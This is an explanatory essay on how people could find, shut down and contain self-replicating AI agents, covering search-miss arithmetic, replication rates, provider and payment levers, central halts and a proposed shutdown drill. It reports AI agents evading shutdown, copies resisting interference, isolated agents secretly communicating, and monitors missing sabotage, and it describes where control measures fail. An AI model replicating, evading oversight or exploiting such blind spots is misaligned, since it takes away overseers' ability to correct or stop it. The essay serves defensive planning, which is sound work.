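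Somebody who finds a misbehaving copy may have no operator to contact. Reid and colleagues describe a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation thinks it has shut down, but which continue to act in its name without oversight. Governments would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. If nobody is directing the agents any more, a call to a foreign government may bring help but can't by itself end the attack.

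Corrections may not reach every copy either. When a provider fixes a dangerous fault in a hosted model, every agent using that model gets the fix, so a thousand hosted copies are as easy to correct as one. Self-contained copies keep the weights they started with, so they don't get the fix. Withdrawing a credential can fail in a similar way. Reid and colleagues note that a decentralised system has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

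Finally, the copies may not stay alike. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that Spore.fun's descendants came to behave differently from one another, so a safety test of the first agent may not apply to later generations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that selection favours copies that resist interference, so a clean-up will tend to leave behind the ones that are hardest to remove. If their descendants inherit the traits that made them hard to remove, the next clean-up will be harder.

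None of this requires the copies to cooperate, but they might. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked out a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many instances can therefore act together even when their developer intends to keep them apart.

### Finding every copy

A search can be very good and still miss some copies. If there are N copies and a search finds each one with probability p, independently of the rest, then

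average number missed = N × (1 − p)

chance of missing none = pᴺ

A search with a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 1,000 copies would miss 10 on average. Its chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To have even a 50 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of finding each one.

If a second search's misses are independent of the first's, each copy has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping both, and the chance that the two searches together catch every copy rises to about 90 per cent. This assumes that the copies do not multiply between the searches.

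The assumption that chances of detection are independent is doubtful. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Twenty attacks escaped every run, and only eight were caught in every run. If each attack had had an independent 50 per cent chance of being caught in each run, the chance of even one escaping all ten would have been about 4 per cent. The test concerned sabotage inside a company, not copies scattered over the internet, but it shows how the same blind spot can make a search fail repeatedly.

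Suppose 990 of the 1,000 copies are on machines that the searchers can inspect and 10 are on machines they can't. The search finds 99 per cent of the copies, as before, but repeating it a hundred times would not find any of the last 10. A search by someone with access to those machines would be more useful than repeating the first one.

### Keeping successors below one per copy

Control doesn't always require finding every copy. R is again the average number of successful children per agent. If copies make new ones at a steady rate for as long as they run, then

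R = average life of a copy ÷ average time between new copies

If each copy makes another every 10 days on average, the population's growth depends on how long copies last. If they last 5 days on average before someone removes them or they fail, R is 0.5 and the population shrinks. If they last 20 days on average, R is 2 and the population grows. Starting from 1,000 copies, the average population after a month would be very different in the two cases.

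| Average life | R | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.5 | About 50 |
| 10 days | 1 | About 1,000 |
| 20 days | 2 | About 4,500 |

The figures are based on the assumptions that a copy can start copying itself immediately, that its chances of making a new copy or of stopping are the same every day, that each new copy is just like the one that made it, and that the copies never run out of suitable machines. In practice the machines would run out, which would slow the growth in the last row.

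In Qu and colleagues' version of the same condition, a lineage persists when its members start new copies faster than people take them down. In the example, each copy starts 0.1 new ones a day, so the lineage dies out if defenders keep removing more than a tenth of the population daily. They can do that without a complete list of the copies and without removing every copy on any single day.

Defenders have to keep removing copies until none remain. If copies lasted 5 days on average, it would take about 108 days to be 99 per cent sure that none of the 1,000 copies or their descendants remained. If the defenders relaxed when 10 were left and the average life went back up to 20 days, the remaining population would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out by luck. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes containment, which an AI system may survive,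 from neutralising the threat, and warns that lifting containment before the threat is gone puts everyone back where they started.

With open-weight models, a population might never reach zero, because anybody who has the weights can launch a new agent, but it could stay small. If people launched one new agent a day, and each agent lasted 5 days and copied itself once every 10 days on average, the population would level off at about 10. A small permanent population may be tolerable if the agents only send spam or commit petty fraud, but it would not be if a single copy could cause a catastrophe.

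Differences between copies are a bigger threat to this kind of control. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 copies last 5 days on average, the other 10 last 20, and new copies inherit their parent's average lifespan. Average R is then about 0.5, and for five weeks the clean-up seems to succeed, with the total falling to fewer than 90. But by then most of the remaining copies are long-lived, and by week 13 the population is back to 1,000. Defenders therefore need to keep R below 1 for every family of copies that passes on its resistance, because the average over the whole population can be below 1 while one family is still growing.

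How long defenders have to shut the copies down depends on how fast they multiply. In Palisade's four-machine chain, each copy took just under an hour, but the target machines were already set up. If agents in the wild could keep up that pace, they would have to last less than an hour on average for R, the average number of copies each agent makes, to stay below 1. Zhou and Freeman guess that small models on household devices would double in number every few days, which would give defenders far more time.

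### METR's threat model and what followed

METR named the problem "rogue replication" in 2024. Its threat model, as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that a related METR threat model, "autonomous replication and adaptation", inspired Anthropic's discussion of how independently its models could act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own threat models. These threat models differed in concept, but all listed self-replication as a core ability, along with others such as acquiring resources.

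*The AI Risk Spectrum*, which draws on METR's 2024 work, lists much the same abilities as RepliBench and adds the ability to adapt to changes in circumstances or security measures. According to the overview, once an AI can replicate reliably, monitoring requests to hosted models and shutting down servers "become ineffective".

Monitoring requests to a hosted model remains the best tool against copies that share it, but is useless against a copy that runs its own model. Shutting down servers shortens the time each copy runs, and if it shortens that time enough, the number of copies falls.

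Since 2024, the evidence that agents can copy themselves has grown stronger, while the leading developers have removed or downgraded replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Palisade showed that an agent's copy could make further copies. Researchers have also become more explicit about the limits of shutdown. Reid and colleagues write that no party can enforce a shutdown across open environments once a population of agents has established itself. Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control affects how common such agents are, but not whether they exist.

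Qu and colleagues offer this as a reply to people who think cloud companies and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. It is a good reply to anyone who expects no such agents to exist. But with ordinary crime, prevalence is most of what matters, and a measure that cuts a million copies to a hundred achieves nearly everything its users could want.

Some have also tried to predict when shutdown will stop working. Hetzscholdt (2026) posted an assessment written by Anthropic's Claude, titled *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*. The dates deserve little weight, partly because the assessment relies heavily on RepliBench results from 2025. Its more useful point is that destroying every machine with a copy would always work, but it would be difficult to destroy them all.

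### Who can stop which copies

Four groups can act against copies, and their power depends on which kind of copy they face.

| Who acts | Copy with its own weights | New agent on a different open-weight model | New agent on the same hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Cannot recall the weights | Can cut off a hosted parent, but not the new agent | Can cut off every copy it recognises |
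| Cloud host | Can close copies on its servers | Can close copies on its servers | Can close the harness, but a new one could start elsewhere |
| Payment service | Can block rent for servers | Can block rent for servers | Can block payment for servers and for the model |
| Device owner | Can remove the copy from that device | Can remove the copy from that device | Can remove the harness from that device |

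An automaton is in the right-hand column, and any company it buys from can stop it, although stopping related copies takes longer if they use different companies. At the other extreme, a copy that runs its own model on a hijacked machine pays nobody, so only the machine's owner, or someone who can cut its power or connection, can do much to stop it.

Payment services have less power over these agents than banks have over ordinary customers. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain itself, so the pressure has to come from the companies that accept the money. If all the copies draw on one wallet that the developer controls, the developer can cut off their funds by emptying it, which isn't possible if each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to appear first because they let developers profit from the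 copies, so this means of shutdown may remain available for a while.

Some agents run on infrastructure designed to keep everybody out. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that when an agent runs on sealed hardware and acts through a blockchain, responsibility is spread across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the agent or stop it. It cites as a precedent The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Halting the fund in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire network. This is a strong precedent for the agent's money but a weaker one for the agent itself, because a program on a blockchain runs on every computer in the network, while an AI model runs on particular chips. The owner of those chips can switch them off without being able to see what is on them.

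#### A central halt and weights that nobody can recall

A developer has far more control over its own machines. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central halt for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the halt covers every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room breaks down.

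Deciding whether to halt an agent takes longer than halting it. Axios reported in September that when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. With the 35 seconds for the halt itself, that makes about half an hour from alarm to halt, which is less than the roughly 54 minutes each copy took in Palisade's chain. If the alarm came when an agent began copying itself at that speed, OpenAI could probably stop it before it finished its first copy. The halt wouldn't stop a copy that was already running on another company's machine.

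Nothing comparable exists for weights that a developer has released. Meta and Alibaba cannot halt the copies of Llama and Qwen that other people have downloaded. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once they are public, so the easiest time to act is before release. They rate limits on releasing open models as ready to use, meaning there are no technical obstacles. Making models run only on approved hardware would leave leaked weights of little use, but by their assessment no working prototypes exist.

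After a model is released, control has to shift from the model to the computers that can run it. Barnett and colleagues consider the technology ready for monitoring or restricting data centres, but not consumer devices. They hope any international halt could exempt personal computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses need very little computing power. The work on television boxes suggests how that exemption could fail. A small model that could copy itself between household devices would force governments to choose between tolerating it and monitoring people's homes.

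#### Permission that runs out

When Control Room fails, it stops model output, which suggests a way to stop copies without a list of them. People could design systems so that a copy stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Credentials that expire quickly work this way. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would each need a valid licence to operate, according to Axios. A copy running on such a chip would stop when the licence lapsed, even if nobody knew it was there.

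This kind of hardware control is the most promising answer to the problem of missed copies, but it is a long way off. Barnett and colleagues put it in their lowest category of readiness. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank accepts that they need strengthening against determined attackers. Older chips without the mechanism would keep working, and all the countries with advanced chips would need to cooperate.

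Licensing would also give the issuer great power over other people's computers. Barnett and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI, and acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over its development. A licence that expires is safer than an agent nobody can stop only if the licensing body is accountable.

#### When ordinary measures fail

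Gruetzemacher considers harsher measures for a catastrophe. He identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The response would start with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. It could then extend to shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and in the most extreme case to shutting off electricity and production. Other researchers at RAND have examined shutting down the internet and detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude, which would disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

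Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a long power failure could threaten the life support of billions of people. Nobody would cut the power to stop agents that send spam, and doing so would be a mistake even against quite damaging malware. Less drastic measures make such a choice less likely. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and that developers and governments coordinate across industries and borders. Without that preparation, officials might have to choose between a slow search and a blackout.

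### Are many independent agents safer than a few?

Supporters of sovereign agents can reply that a few central systems are the greater danger. With many independent agents, the argument goes, no single company, government or faulty model would control everything, and well-behaved agents would keep the bad ones in check. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes the system they have in mind, in which agents have identities independent of any human operator, own property and build reputations, so that they can trust one another without a central intermediary. The paper presents this as an economic vision and doesn't claim that many agents are safer.

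If everybody depends on one model, a single bad update can affect them all, and so can whoever controls the company that makes it. If ten agents each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten have one is 1 in 10 billion. If the agents share a model and any fault would come from the model, the chance is 10 per cent.

But with independent faults, the chance that at least one of the ten agents goes wrong is about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single agent. Having many agents makes it less likely that they all fail but more likely that some do. Whether that is safer depends on how much harm one bad agent can do before somebody stops it. The harm may be small if the agent can't copy itself, but if it can and R is above 1, a single bad agent may be enough to cause serious harm.

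Copies are unlikely to be independent of one another, since they begin with the same weights, the same software and often much the same instructions. Agents from different owners may not be much more independent. Reid and colleagues warn that many may rely on the same few models without anyone outside being able to check. One party can also register many identities and appear as many agents. The 1,200 OpenAI agents are another reason to doubt that agents will act independently, because their developer had intended them to work separately.

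Good agents may not be able to restrain bad ones. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a forum post, describes the idea that they will as a "numbers game": if researchers solve alignment, the aligned AIs can fight for control as hard as the rogue ones, and the larger side should win. The post objects that an aligned AI would also have to worry about its own creations going rogue. This objection is serious for agents that create other agents and write their instructions.

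Experiments also give little reason for confidence that groups of agents can police one another. Reid and colleagues cite one in which agents played a version of Werewolf, a party game where players try to identify hidden deceivers. The deceivers won 70 per cent of games, compared with about half when competent people play. In group debates, adding one persuasive agent that argued for a false answer reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Games and debates differ from contests over servers, and better models may do better, but the defenders in these experiments started with a majority and often lost.

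Wen's automatons would have another reason not to police other agents. They have to earn enough to cover their own upkeep, and they would lose money on an investigation unless somebody else paid for it.

The proponents' reply also confuses agents' independence from each other with their independence from people. Having different models, owners and hosts protects against a single point of failure, and each agent can still have a person who can stop it. Making the agents independent of people as well adds nothing to that protection and removes the means of dealing with agents that fail. The remaining argument for doing so is that people might misuse their control. That is a real worry about governments and large companies, but court-enforced limits on who may order a shutdown address it at much less risk.

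### A shutdown drill

Whether people could keep a population of copies under control depends mostly on how long copies last and how often different searchers miss the same copies. Companies could measure both without releasing anything that copies itself. A referee would place 1,000 harmless marker programs with cooperating cloud hosts, businesses and volunteers at home, and keep the only complete list. The markers would only record when somebody found them and switched them off.

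Two teams would then search separately. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and the same method works here:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If one team found 900 markers, the other found 800, and 750 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 960. Together the teams would have found 950, so they would believe only 10 were missing. The referee, who knows there were 1,000, could tell them that 50 were missing, because both teams had tended to overlook the same places. There would be no referee in a real emergency, so it would help to know beforehand how far such estimates fall short.

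The drill should also time every step, from the first report until the provider, host, payment company or owner acts. Some markers should be placed with companies in other countries that have never dealt with the organisers, since prior agreements would make the response look faster than it would be in a real incident. Combining these times with copying rates from experiments on isolated networks would give an estimate of R for each kind of machine.

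If R were below 1 on every kind of machine, including neglected household devices, the claim that nobody could control a population of copies would be wrong for the models tested. If R were above 1 on one kind of machine, money should go toward removing copies from those machines faster or making the machines harder to break into. The organisers would have to repeat the exercise as models improved, because if a copy made a successor every day instead of every ten days, the same defenders would have a tenth of the time to remove it first.
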